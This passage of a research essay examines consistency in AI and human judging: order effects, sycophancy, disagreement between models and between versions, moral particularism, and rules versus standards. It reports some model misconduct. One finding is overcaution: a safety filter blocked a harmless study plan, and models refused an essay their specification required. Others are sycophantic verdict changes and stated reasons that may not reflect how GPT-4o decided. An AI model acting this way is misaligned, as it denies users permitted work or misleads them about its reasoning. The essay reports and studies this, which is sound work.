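The format of the conversation can affect a model's verdict more than the order does. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its earlier verdict 11% of the time when the prompt contained only an argument against that verdict, and 55% of the time when the prompt also included its earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user.

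*Study*, a June 2026 Scottish Legal News article, reports the researchers' warning that AI judges could favour parties who can afford better lawyers or better AI tools, a problem human courts also have. No human judges decided these 15 disputes on the same arguments, so the experiment can't show whether models are easier to sway than people.

### The order of evidence and the people in the case

*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) includes a human comparison. It used six simplified Polish criminal cases that judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and laypeople had rated in an earlier experiment. Each case had a part suggesting guilt and a part suggesting innocence, in either order, and the reader rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10.

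People, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 all gave higher ratings when the incriminating part came last. Based on the reported statistics, the order moved GPT-4o's ratings by roughly 1.5 points and GPT-5.2's by about 0.4. Lowering the temperature made almost no difference, so the effect isn't just random variation.

Asking for a provisional rating halfway through also changed the final rating. It increased the influence of whatever people read last. It made GPT-4o rate defendants as guiltier regardless of which part came first, but had this effect on GPT-5.2 only when the incriminating part came last.

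Bessis and colleagues tried to remove the order effect with better instructions. Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced it by about 0.3 points. But telling GPT-5.2 to reason carefully and be ready to justify its rating nearly doubled the effect, increasing it by about 0.4 points. A court could instead have the model rate each case in both orders and average the ratings, at least when the evidence divides as neatly as it does here.

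Details about the people involved can also influence models. Liu (2026) tested five models in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* and compared their answers with published results for people. The models rated a student's moral character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale if a classmate had broken her iPad, while people rated it 0.5 points higher. The models ordered a prestigious company to pay 1.6 to 3 times as much for discrimination as an ordinary one, while people ordered it to pay 3 times as much. An expert witness's university influenced the models less than it influenced people.

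These comparisons are rough because the models read altered versions of the original stories and each average came from only ten runs. Some of the differences may also be relevant. For example, a prestigious company may be able to afford a larger penalty. No similar reason justifies the effect of the broken iPad, since having something broken doesn't make its owner a better person.

### Error or justice

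Klerman and Spamann call any departure from the law an error. This fits the view of formalists, who think judges should decide cases by legal rules and precedents alone. Legal realists think judges also respond to morality and policy, and many think this is often good. On their view, the rulings that avoided the damages cap may reflect a better understanding of a judge's job than GPT-5's rulings do.

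The judges' written opinions give some support to each side. In the South Dakota versions, 26 judges departed from what the researchers considered the correct law. Fourteen of them said that the parties lived in different states, because they considered where the parties lived by the time of the trial instead of at the time of the accident. That looks like a plain mistake, and GPT-4o made it too, in 12 of its 21 wrong rulings. Other judges gave reasons that the standard seems to allow. One called the shared home "trivial" compared with the many connections to Kansas. In Wyoming, both judges who refused to apply the cap cited a public policy exception.

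Judges' written opinions are poor evidence of their motives, however. None of the judges in the war crimes experiment mentioned sympathy, although it seems to have influenced their verdicts. A judge who disliked the cap might have used the parties' later addresses as a respectable reason to avoid it.

Posner's main argument against the models is that they resemble law students. He asked the audience at an April 2026 lecture, "Would you want law students to be judges?", according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* In *Judge AI*, he and Saran say that anyone who considers GPT-4o the better judge must also think students would make better judges than professionals.

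Students lack experience of trials, witnesses and the effects of their rulings, which is reason enough to keep them off the bench, but they could still be better than judges at this one task. The judges' performance on it wasn't reassuring. They responded to precedent in the wrong direction, and three of them reversed a conviction after giving reasons for upholding it. Remorse after a war might justify mercy in sentencing, but it is a weak reason to find someone not guilty of aiding the crimes.

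The damages cap is a better example for the realists, since Posner and Saran note that 14 state supreme courts have struck down such caps. But realism explains only why judges depart from the law, not why they disagreed with each other. When the parties lived in Kansas and the case was in South Dakota, 17 judges refused to apply the cap and six applied it. If the cap is unjust, the six wrongly cost the plaintiff $500,000, and if the law requires it, the 17 were wrong. All the judges could have been right only if the standard permits either answer, in which case the plaintiff's compensation depended on which judge she got.

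The reason the models behave like formalists is uncertain. Posner and Saran attribute it to models learning from the "official story" of law. Judicial opinions present each verdict as the result of rules and precedents, whatever the judge's actual reasons were, so a model trained on them learns to decide cases the way judges say they do.

One of their tests also raises a doubt about the reasons the models gave. They told GPT-4o to decide the remorseful man's appeal, with the precedent supporting his conviction, according to each of five judicial philosophies. It upheld the conviction every time, citing the law as a formalist and explaining why the law was good policy as a realist. Yet when they asked how five fictional judges with those philosophies would rule, it predicted that two would reverse. GPT-4o's verdict was consistent, but the reasons it gave may have had little to do with how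 it reached that verdict.

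## Disagreement between models and between versions of one model

An office that sends every file to one language model gets rid of disagreement between officers, but it still has to choose the model. In the car-crash experiment, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 were each consistent, yet they reached opposite results in every Wyoming case. The choice of model would have been worth $500,000 to one side or the other.

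### Whether to break a contract

Suppose a supplier has promised goods to one customer and then gets a better offer from another. The supplier could break the first contract, compensate the first customer in full and still earn more than by keeping it. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes thought the duty to keep a contract was only a duty to pay damages for breaking it. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin objects that deliberate breach wrongs the customer in a way that damages alone can't remedy.

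In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner describes how he and Matthew Krzus put this kind of case to five AI systems and collected 158,388 decisions. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breach every time, Gemini Pro 71.3% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. Every model correctly calculated that breach became profitable at about $2,001, so calculation errors don't explain the difference.

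GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each gave nearly uniform advice, but they disagreed with each other about 96% of the time. By the earlier calculation, if each case has one right answer, their average error rate was at least 48%. If Holmes and Shiffrin both describe acceptable ways to treat a promise, the models may have made no errors, but the client's advice still depended on which model the law firm used.

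The same instruction could also move models in opposite directions. Telling the models to act as the client's attorney raised Claude Opus 4.1's rate of recommending breach by 24.4 percentage points and lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 21.0.

### Twelve models and 300,000 trade-offs

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for disagreement over a much wider range of values.

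1. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations.
2. AI models wrote requests that set the two values in a pair against each other. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats.
3. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request.
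4. An automated process scored each answer on both values, from 0 (extremely opposed to the value) to 6 (extremely in favour).
5. The disagreement score was the standard deviation of the twelve scores on one value or the other, whichever was larger.

The researchers counted a standard deviation of 1.5 or more across the models' scores as high disagreement. Either an even split or a single extreme outlier can reach that threshold. If six models score 2 and six score 5, the standard deviation is exactly 1.5. If one model scores 0 and the other eleven score 6, it is about 1.66.

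Of more than 300,000 scenarios, over 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 produced wide divergence across most of the models. These figures are weak evidence of how often models disagree on ordinary requests, because the researchers designed the scenarios to force a choice. The disagreement score uses one answer per model, so it includes some of the variation that would appear if each model answered the same scenario again.

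Models from the same company often disagreed too. After removing near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues found 9,245 scenarios in which Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet were at least three points apart, 10,160 for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and 21,953 for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Some of the Claude disagreements came from a safety filter on Opus that was meant to stop biological weapons but also blocked a harmless request for a study plan in synthetic biology. If an office says only that it uses Claude or GPT, its tenants don't know which model will be used to judge their cases.

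### Error, an open question or an unclear instruction

When two models disagree, at least one may be wrong, the question may have more than one acceptable answer, or their instructions may be unclear. Zhang and colleagues could partly separate these explanations for OpenAI's models because the company publishes a specification of how they should behave. Three AI graders checked the answers of five OpenAI models against it, using 1,000 scenarios from each group.

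| How the five models did | Random scenarios | Scenarios with high disagreement among OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| All complied | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| Some complied | 22.8% | 77.0% |
| None clearly complied | 1.1% | 5.1% |

The researchers emphasise the last row because if five very different answers all seem to break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. One such scenario involved a request for information that could be dangerous or serve legitimate research. Refusing went against the instruction to assume good intentions, and answering went against the safety rules.

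But this accounts for only about one in twenty of the high-disagreement scenarios. In most of the others, some models complied and some didn't, which looks more like error by some of them, at least as the specification defines it. In the 17.9%, the specification allowed widely different answers. For example, all the models refused to explain how to build a gun from household items, but only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves. These shares are rough, since any two graders agreed only 68% to 77% of the time.

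Models that agreed with each other didn't always follow the specification either. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the specification required them to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion.

*CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, 2026) tested whether telling every model which value comes first removes disagreement, as it should if unclear instructions cause most of it. The study used ten small and medium-sized models and 90 dilemmas. Without instructions, nine of the ten models mostly behaved as if avoiding direct physical harm mattered more than reducing total harm. The researchers then gave them explicit priorities, such as people before animals and animals before robots. Depending on the model, 14% to 27% of choices went against these priorities both before and after the instructions.

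Some of these choices were plain mistakes. One model, told to put people before robots, chose to push a maintenance worker off a ledge to save four robots because the robots could rescue people later. Most of the models usually declined to push a man off a footbridge even when the stated priorities required it, but this is harder to call a mistake because many people would think it was right. Larger models may follow instructions like these better.

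### Easy and disputed cases

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, asked five models for yes-or-no verdicts on 100 moral scenarios, three times each, with and without a period of reasoning before the answer. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Madur measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, the coefficient from the human rights study:

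alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The expected disagreement is smaller when one verdict is much more common than the other.

Without reasoning, alpha was 0.78. The published figures imply that pairs of models disagreed on about 10% of scenarios on average, compared with about 44% expected by chance. A single model varied less between runs. Its verdict changed across three identical runs on at most seven of the 100 scenarios, so two of its runs would differ on less than 5% on average.

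All five models agreed on 79 scenarios. On the other 21, alpha was only 0.08, partly because Madur chose scenarios with at least one dissenter. Even if each had exactly one, alpha could barely have exceeded 0.2. The average level of agreement implies that 15 of the 21 split four to one and six split three to two. On the footbridge dilemma, for instance, four models called it wrong to push a stranger to his death to save five people, while Gemini 3 Flash called it permissible and reported its confidence as five out of five.

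Reasoning seemed to bring the models closer together on the disputed scenarios. The average number of model pairs that agreed, out of ten, rose from 5.4 to 6.7, and alpha rose from 0.08 to 0.23, though the rise in alpha was not statistically significant. Some of the increase would probably have appeared without any reasoning, because Madur had selected these scenarios for the models' disagreement in their first answers. Some of that disagreement was random, so a second set of answers would tend to show less of it. After reasoning, a model dissented on four of the 79 scenarios that had been unanimous, and alpha over all 100 scenarios rose only from 0.78 to 0.79. Depending on the model, reasoning changed the verdict on 1% to 9% of scenarios and the ethical theory named in support on 9% to 19%.

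The sample is small, and Madur wrote the scenarios without an independent panel to check them. Still, most of the scenarios on which the models disagreed concern questions that people also argue about, such as flag desecration, inheritance tax and research on animals, so disagreement between models is a useful warning. A housing office could run each file through several models and send the files on which they disagree to an officer. It couldn't safely assume that unanimous decisions are correct, since models can share an error.

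### Differences between companies

The choice of models for such a panel matters because models from one company tend to have similar moral leanings. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave 21 models from six companies 116 short scenarios from a survey of Americans. Each scenario describes an act that mainly violates one value, such as care, fairness or loyalty, and the models rated how wrong the act was from 0 to 4. In a loyalty scenario, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year.

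On average, the models judged offences against care, fairness and liberty more harshly than the American respondents did, and offences against loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. OpenAI's models were especially lenient about disloyalty. Most ratings were averages of ten answers, so random scatter probably doesn't explain why they grouped by company. Kirgis suggests the grouping may come from the training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from text, but couldn't test this in the study.

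For almost all the companies, larger and newer models were further from the human average than smaller and older ones. This suggests that an office can get different moral judgments just by accepting an upgrade. Being further from the average doesn't make a model worse at moral judgment, since average American opinion isn't a standard of moral truth.

### When a new version takes over

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) compares reviews of the same small sample of papers by the five versions of Claude Opus that Anthropic released between February and September 2026. The papers had been submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Human reviewers often disagree about a paper's scientific merit, which calls for evaluation even though it isn't a moral question.

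| Reviewer | Share of papers or reviews rated for acceptance |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% |
| Human reviewers | 31% |

Between the first version and the last, 15 of 22 papers went from acceptance to rejection and none went the other way. Rerunning either version changed the result for only one paper. The acceptance rate fell by 52 percentage points in a larger test with 183 randomly chosen papers, and by 53 points between two Gemini models compared on 60 papers. But five of 11 updates from one generation to the next, across three companies, changed the acceptance rate by 12 points or less.

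Between versions 4.6 and 5.5, Opus changed mostly in how strict it was. Both versions estimated where each of 57 papers ranked among all submissions, and their estimates correlated at 0.73. Two runs of the same version correlated at 0.87 or 0.94, so the ranking changed somewhat too. When both versions were told that about 30% of papers are accepted, version 4.6 accepted 92% and version 5.5 still accepted 12%.

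The evidence on moral and political questions is less detailed. *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (2026) found clear political shifts from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, with newer versions appearing less left-leaning. Kirgis found that newer models put less weight on loyalty and authority, which American conservatives tend to value more than liberals do. The two studies used different tests, so their results don't contradict each other, but they provide no simple rule for predicting an update's effects. Users also can't assume that a newer model is better. *The Moving Target* (2026) compared adjacent generations of open chat models on tests of trustworthiness. Scores changed by eight percentage points on average, compared with about two expected by chance, and nearly half of the changes were declines.

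A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared August and October results for ChatGPT-5, which had the same name in OpenAI's developer service both times. In August it showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good, but by October the balance had reversed. ChatGPT-4o behaved about the same in both months, so a difference in testing method is a less likely explanation.

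Huang also documents a case in which a model's behaviour changed while its name stayed the same, although answers to his repeated moral dilemmas were mostly stable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8% of the time when asked again two weeks later, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 97.5% of the time after four weeks. GPT-5.6-Luna did so only 85.6% of the time over two weeks or less, but its changes in opposite directions almost exactly cancelled out, which suggests random variation rather than a shift in its moral judgments.

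### Fixing the version and retesting old cases

Suppose tenants A and E submit identical files, one the day before an update and the other the day after. If the new version is stricter by as much as Opus 5.5 was, A may get a waiver and E may have to pay, even though both versions have the same name and come from the same company. A new judge in a court usually takes over some of the cases, but an update can replace the model deciding all of them overnight.

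The office could keep using one version of the model. Rizner suggests that parties to a contract who expect to rely on AI advice might agree on a "model of record" in advance. Keeping one version would treat A and E alike for as long as the company offered it unchanged, and an office that ran a downloadable model on its own computers wouldn't depend on the company. But keeping a version also preserves its mistakes. The office would have kept a lenient judge if it had settled on Opus 4.6, or a strict one if it had waited for Opus 5.5.

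Retesting a model on old cases after an update can show what has changed. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) recommends first comparing two sets of answers from the same model, as in the tests of rewording, to see how much apparent change is only noise. Kaplan's test, with 30 questions on each trait in six wordings, could detect shifts of about 3 percentage points in a steady model and 6 to 11 in noisier ones.

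The test has to use the same settings as the office. Kaplan trained a small Qwen model on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful, and then checked whether it declined power and resources it didn't need. With reasoning on, its answers looked almost unchanged. With reasoning off, the share of good answers was 30 percentage points lower than after training on correct advice. An overall score can also hide a change that affects only one kind of case, so the office should check files involving illness, job loss and repeated lateness separately.

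Old cases are less useful if their outcomes were in the new model's training data. Guo found that Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 of the already decided papers it reported recognising, compared with about five expected acceptances. A housing office's private files are less likely to be in the training data than published court decisions or famous dilemmas.

The office can retest to find out which verdicts have changed, but someone still has to read those files and decide which version was right. If the new version was right, the office may owe refunds to tenants who paid under the old one.

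## The particularist objection to uniform principles

Moral particularists doubt that good judgment means checking each verdict against written principles, as an office might do to decide which version of a model judged a file correctly. Jonathan Dancy, the British philosopher who has done most to develop the view, thinks that moral questions have right answers but that a good judge doesn't need principles to find them. If he is right, a machine could apply the same sensible principles to every tenant and still go wrong whenever a case had an unusual feature.

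Particularism has to be more than the view that details matter, which hardly anyone denies. Chappell (2005), reviewing Dancy's *Ethics without Principles*, points out that it can't just mean that circumstances alter cases, or that nobody should reach moral decisions mechanically.

### Dancy's argument

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Dancy distinguishes two kinds of principle. An absolute principle condemns or approves every act of a certain type, as in "breaking a promise is always wrong". A contributory principle says only that a feature always counts for or against an act, and other features may outweigh it. The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross built a theory on contributory principles in 1930. For Ross, a promise always gives some reason to keep it, even when a stronger reason wins. Dancy rejects both kinds, and his argument runs roughly like this:

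1. A feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it, or not count at all, in another.
2. If so, no finite set of principles fixes what each feature counts for in every case.
3. So good moral judgment doesn't consist in applying principles.

Dancy calls the first premise the holism of reasons. *Ethics without Principles* defends a more cautious conclusion than the one in the third line. It allows that some features may always count the same way, and claims only that moral thought doesn't depend on a suitable supply of principles.

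Most of the support for holism comes from examples, and *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), a course handout, collects several of Dancy's. If I borrow a book from you, I normally have a reason to return it. But if you stole it from the library, Dancy thinks I have no reason to return it to you. Pleasure usually counts in favour of an act, but when a boy squashes worms for fun, his enjoyment makes the act worse.

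Ross could say that I still have a reason to return the stolen book to you, but that the library's claim outweighs it. The two descriptions lead to the same act, but they can differ about what I owe you afterwards. Väyrynen (2011), in *Moral Particularism*, explains that an outweighed reason stays in force and may leave a duty to compensate someone, or at least grounds for regret. If I break a promise to meet you because I have to take someone to hospital, I should apologise. I don't seem to owe a thief an apology for taking the book back to the library, which favours Dancy's description.

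The worm example is less convincing, because a utilitarian who thinks that all pleasure is good can say that the boy's pleasure counts in favour of the act but shows something unattractive about the boy.

Dancy also argues from reasons for belief. If something looks red to me, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if I know that a drug has swapped red and blue in my vision, its looking red is a reason to believe it is blue. He finds it strange to suppose that moral reasons follow a different logic from all other reasons. His opponents can reply that the full reason in the normal case is that the thing looks red to someone with normal eyesight.

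### Favourers, enablers and default reasons

That reply depends on the distinction between a reason and its background conditions. Dancy calls a fact a favourer if it counts in favour of an act. An enabler lets a favourer count without itself counting for the act, and a disabler stops a favourer from counting. My promise to help you move house is a favourer. The fact that I promised freely is an enabler, because it lets the promise count but is not itself a reason to help. Other facts strengthen or weaken a reason. If someone is in trouble, for example, my reason to help is stronger when nobody else is nearby.

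Dancy argues that some features are default reasons, which count in a certain direction unless something stops them. Without default reasons, holism would seem to put every feature on the same level, as if the colour of someone's shoelaces mattered as much as killing. Pain, for example, makes an act worse unless something about the case prevents it, so we need an explanation only when pain doesn't make the act worse.

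Marcello Guarini finds this test unreliable. He imagines people trapped in a cave because a large man is stuck in the only exit, and considers three ways out: killing him, gravely wounding him, and asking him to make an effort. Guarini argues that even if killing the man is permissible because it saves everyone, the killing still counts against the act but is outweighed. Some people assume that it stops counting, but then killing him should be morally similar to asking him to move, when it is clearly much more similar to wounding him. Guarini often has to explain this to colleagues, although on Dancy's test only departures from the default should need explaining.

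### Principles that allow for exceptions

Generalists, who think morality depends on principles, can write the exceptions into the principles. My reason to return the book is then that I borrowed it from its rightful owner, and my reason to keep a promise is that I made it freely and promised nothing immoral.

Dancy replies that the list has no obvious stopping point. He argues that even a complete list would fail to distinguish a reason from its enablers, and so would guarantee only that there is a reason somewhere in it. *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* doubts that the list would grow very long, since it is hard to think of more than three or four enablers for any of Dancy's examples.

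The difference between a reason and its enablers matters much more to a philosopher explaining why an act is right than to someone writing a program. A program with the rule that people should keep promises they made freely will give the same verdicts whether their freedom is part of the reason or only an enabler. An exception that nobody had listed, however, would lead the program to give wrong verdicts.

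Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge attack the second premise. They accept holism for the sake of argument but deny that it rules out principles. Väyrynen gives an example of a principle that fits holism: the fact that an act promotes pleasure is a reason to do it, unless the pleasure is sadistic. The principle specifies when pleasure counts in favour of an act and when it does not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), McKeever and Ridge read Kant in the same way, as holding that happiness counts in favour of an act only if it is consistent with the moral law.

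This reply succeeds against the argument as stated, because the second premise doesn't follow from holism alone. Dancy answers that if reasons vary with context, any principles that happened to capture them would be "cosmic accidents". McKeever and Ridge respond that this depends on what goodness is. If being good just is being a pleasure without malice, it is no accident that a principle about pleasure and malice holds in every case.

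They also argue that the exceptions must be finite in number. People sometimes know that an act is right, and under holism this requires them to be sensitive to anything that could cancel the reasons for it. Nobody could do that if there were infinitely many such things. Critics answer that knowledge doesn't require ruling out every possibility. The housing officer can know that A was in hospital without excluding every way of forging a discharge letter.

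Väyrynen describes and defends a different approach that needs no complete list. Under a hedged principle, something is bad in suitable conditions, and the principle avoids being trivial if it can explain what makes conditions suitable. For example, unequal shares of well-being may be bad because they are unfair or fail to benefit everyone. That would also explain the exceptions, such as an inequality that results from people's own choices, or one that makes everyone better off. A judge who understood the explanation could recognise an exception that no one had foreseen, but she would need more than a list of features, because she would have to judge whether the particular inequality was unfair.

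### Learning right from wrong

The most ambitious reply concerns how anyone learns to use moral words. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith describe someone who hears that an act broke a promise and judges it wrong. She then learns that breaking the promise saved a life, and decides it was right. Later still, she learns that many more people died as a result, and goes back to her first verdict. Each time, ordinary facts change her mind. Their argument goes on roughly as follows:

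1. People learn what "right" and "wrong" mean from a limited number of cases.
2. They can then apply the words to cases they have never seen.
3. They could not do so if right acts had nothing in common that ordinary, non-moral terms could describe.
4. So right acts share a pattern, and a principle could state it.

Dancy answered the charge in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999). He agrees that the cases people learn from must be similar in some way, but denies that only a generalist can accept similarities of the right sort. His encyclopedia entry compares moral learning with learning the word "and". Competent speakers understand it in "two and two make four" and in "And what do you think you are doing?", though Dancy sees no core meaning common to all its uses. Similarly, an experienced judge knows the kinds of difference cruelty can make and looks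 to see which it makes in the case at hand. In *Shapelessness and predication*, Tsu also finds no compelling argument that right acts must share a pattern.

The pattern argument is persuasive about learning, because someone who picks up nothing general from old cases has no way to approach a new one. But the last step needs more support, since a learner might pick up a pattern that nobody can put into words. People easily recognise a friend's face, for example, without being able to write instructions that would let a stranger do it. A pattern like that would be enough for moral learning even though it couldn't be written down as rules.

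### A network trained on killing and letting die

Dancy suggested that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral rules. These programs learn by adjusting the strength of connections between many simple units. *Rules*, a paper on the same idea, argues that no living creature could search through its countless rules and apply the relevant ones in time to act. It compares moral knowledge with the skill of a pianist or chess master. A computer can search a long list of rules very quickly, so this argument about people doesn't rule out rule-based machines.

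Guarini tested Dancy's suggestion with a small network. In each case, one of two people, Jack and Jill, killed the other or allowed the other to die. The motives and consequences varied. He trained the network on 59 cases, each labeled "permissible" or "impermissible", and tested it on 267 others. He gave it no moral rules and no information about which cases were alike.

The network learned to treat killing and letting die differently. When someone killed to escape an imposed burden, it answered "impermissible" in all 33 test cases. When someone allowed a death for the same reason, it answered "permissible" in all 33. Guarini then gave it fragments of cases to find out what each feature contributed:

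| Input | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Jill kills Jack | Impermissible |
| Jill (blank) Jack, and is freed from an imposed burden | Permissible |
| Jill kills Jack, and is freed from an imposed burden | Impermissible |

The first two results suggest that killing counts against an act and escaping a burden counts for it. The third could mean that killing outweighs escaping a burden, or that the combination matters in a way that its parts don't explain. To decide between these, Guarini looked at the network's internal representation of the cases. On one measure of distance, a case of killing to escape a burden lay closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, although the network classified it as impermissible. This makes sense if one feature counts for the act and the other against it, but is hard to explain if they count only in combination. He concludes that the network relies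 on implicit contributory standards, in which a feature always counts on the same side but its weight can vary.

A network can learn to classify moral cases without stated rules, as Dancy hoped, and still end up with something like Ross's principles. But this result is better evidence about the network than about morality, because Guarini chose the training verdicts. If no feature in the training cases counts for an action in one case and against it in another, the network gets no training in such reversals. A better test of holism would include these reversals and check whether the network handles new cases of that kind.

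Guarini also argues that a judge for whom features had no general tendencies would be a giant lookup table, with nothing to apply to a new case. This argument counts against extreme holism but not against Dancy's default reasons. Guarini leaves room for a compromise, using the idea of a surveyable standard, one short and simple enough to use in reasoning, which is also central to *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*. Moral features might have strong tendencies that every learner must pick up, but too many exceptions for anyone to state. Morality would then have the general structure that generalists defend, although nobody could write it down, as particularists maintain.

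### What particularists accept about like cases

Some critics say that consistency in ethics just means treating the same feature as the same reason everywhere. Dancy replies that consistency in other beliefs requires only that they can all be true together, and he sees no reason to ask for more in ethics. This doesn't allow arbitrary verdicts, because particularists accept that two cases identical in every relevant respect deserve the same verdict, since a moral difference requires some other difference (the supervenience mentioned earlier). But they deny that anyone can tell whether two cases are alike by checking them against a short list of features.

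Much of the evidence against human judges therefore stands. An officer who waives A's fee in March and charges it in April, after reading the same file, can't appeal to holism, because nothing in the file has changed. The immigration judges whose grant rates differed by more than 80 percentage points can't appeal to it either, at least if the claims had right answers.

The particularist objection applies more strongly to tests of invariance, because they assume that researchers know which details are irrelevant. A detail that is trivial in most stories may matter in one, as the narrator's height and weight probably did in the Reddit post about body image. *The Context Sensitivity Paradox* (2026) studies this problem using business dilemmas given to 300 managers and three language models from 2024. One version of a layoff decision affected "50 employees in manufacturing division", while another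 named Maria Rodriguez, a single mother of three who had worked there for 12 years, along with 49 colleagues. Such changes shifted both the managers' and the models' recommendations. According to the paper, believers in universal principles will see the results as bias, while particularists will see them as moral sensitivity.

Particularists and generalists needn't divide so neatly. Under holism, a name could matter in some cases, but a particularist could still judge that it doesn't matter in the layoffs. The longer description also adds facts about service and children that many generalists would consider relevant. And none of the changes explained about a third of the variation in the answers, which neither camp has any reason to defend.

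Generalists and particularists differ over what a judge has to say when two similar cases get different verdicts. A generalist may demand a principle that separates the cases, while a particularist may ask only for a reason. Some philosophers would require only that a relevant difference exist, even if the judge has no idea what it is. The human judges Downes describes, who sense differences they can't name, could meet only this last requirement.

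An auditor cannot tell such a judge from a prejudiced one. Any two files differ in something, so an officer who dislikes C can always claim to sense a difference. Dancy's remedy for such self-deception is to look again at the case, as hard as one can. Generalists find this unrealistic and would rather people adopted principles before their own interests are at stake. The evidence on bail judges gives the generalists some support, since most of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. But a tenth of them did better, and a strict ban on overrides would have blocked their improvements too.

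### Tenant C's record

Tenant C was in hospital when the rent fell due and has paid late four times before. In the usual run of cases, such a record counts in favour of charging the fee. What it counts for here depends on why C was late:

| Reason for the four earlier late payments | What the record supports |
|---|---|
| C forgot each time | Charging the fee |
| C's bank delayed the transfers | Neither verdict |
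| C was having treatment for the same illness each time | Waiving the fee, since the illness has often kept C from paying |

A formula that gives each late payment a fixed weight can be correct for only one row, because the weight can't be positive, zero and negative at once.

A generalist can reasonably answer that the office should count only lateness that the tenant could have avoided. This principle fits all three rows, and like Väyrynen's account of inequality, it also explains them, provided the fee is meant to discourage avoidable lateness. A particularist will look for a further exception. Suppose C once spent the rent on a taxi to get a neighbour's injured child to hospital. C could have paid on time by leaving the child without help, but few people would blame C for paying late. The generalist can add "without a good reason" to the principle to cover this case, but the officer then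 has to decide what counts as a good reason, because the principle doesn't define it.

A machine that applies fixed rules faces the same practical problem whichever side is right about C. Suppose the application form records 20 yes-or-no facts. They can combine in 2²⁰ ways, or 1,048,576, and a program could store a verdict for each, so a finite rulebook for the form always exists. But the rulebook can't take the taxi into account unless the form has a box for it, and a fact the form leaves out can change how the recorded facts ought to count.

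The objection applies less clearly to a system that learns from many cases. A language model that reads C's letters can take account of the taxi even if nobody listed it as a factor, and nothing forces it to give late payments the same weight each time. If the office tells the model to charge everyone with more than three late payments, and the model follows that instruction, the objection applies again. Without such an instruction, the model can respond to the whole case, but it may respond badly. For example, it might have learned from past decisions to hold every late payment against a tenant, whatever the cause.

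The office could check this by giving the model three versions of C's file, one for each row of the table, and seeing whether the verdict changes in the right direction. To mark the answers, someone in the office would first have to judge what C deserves in each version.

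## Rules and standards as routes to uniform decisions

The housing office could decide once, in writing, what tenants like C deserve, or leave each officer to judge case by case. "Waive the fee for anyone who was in hospital when the rent fell due" is a rule, while "Waive the fee for anyone who had a good reason to pay late" is a standard. The distinction isn't sharp. Current Affairs' *How To Live Without Rules* (2018) contrasts "No shirt, no shoes, no service" with a requirement of "appropriate attire", but even the first needs interpreting when a customer arrives in a string vest.

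A clear rule makes officers agree by telling them to ignore most of the file. Some of what they ignore may matter.

### Counting the errors

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer gave the standard account of this problem in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). On his view, a rule is a generalisation that people follow even when it doesn't serve its purpose. Suppose a restaurant bans dogs because they tend to annoy the diners. The ban is over-inclusive, because it keeps out a quiet guide dog, and under-inclusive, because it does nothing about a customer who plays loud music. A manager who turned away only the annoying dogs would avoid the first mistake but would no longer be following the rule.

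The hospital rule has both faults. Suppose 100 tenants pay late and the fee exists to discourage avoidable lateness. Thirty of them couldn't have paid on time and deserve a waiver, while the other 70 should pay. Eighteen of the 30 were in hospital, and the other 12 had excuses such as a bank error or a week at a child's bedside. Four of the 70 were also in hospital, but only for an hour's planned treatment, and could easily have paid that day. The rule therefore charges 12 tenants who deserve a waiver and excuses four who should pay.

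Now suppose the office adopts the "good reason" standard, and each officer misjudges 10% of the files of each kind, independently of the others. Two such officers disagree about 18% of files, as in the earlier calculation.

| Policy | Wrong charges | Wrong waivers | All errors | Files on which two officers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital rule | 12 | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| "Good reason", officers wrong 10% of the time | 3 | 7 | 10 | 18 |
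| "Good reason", officers wrong 20% of the time | 6 | 14 | 20 | 32 |

The standard produces much more disagreement than the rule even with the better officers, though it produces fewer errors. With the worse officers, it produces more of both. The two policies produce the same number of errors when officers misjudge 16% of the files.

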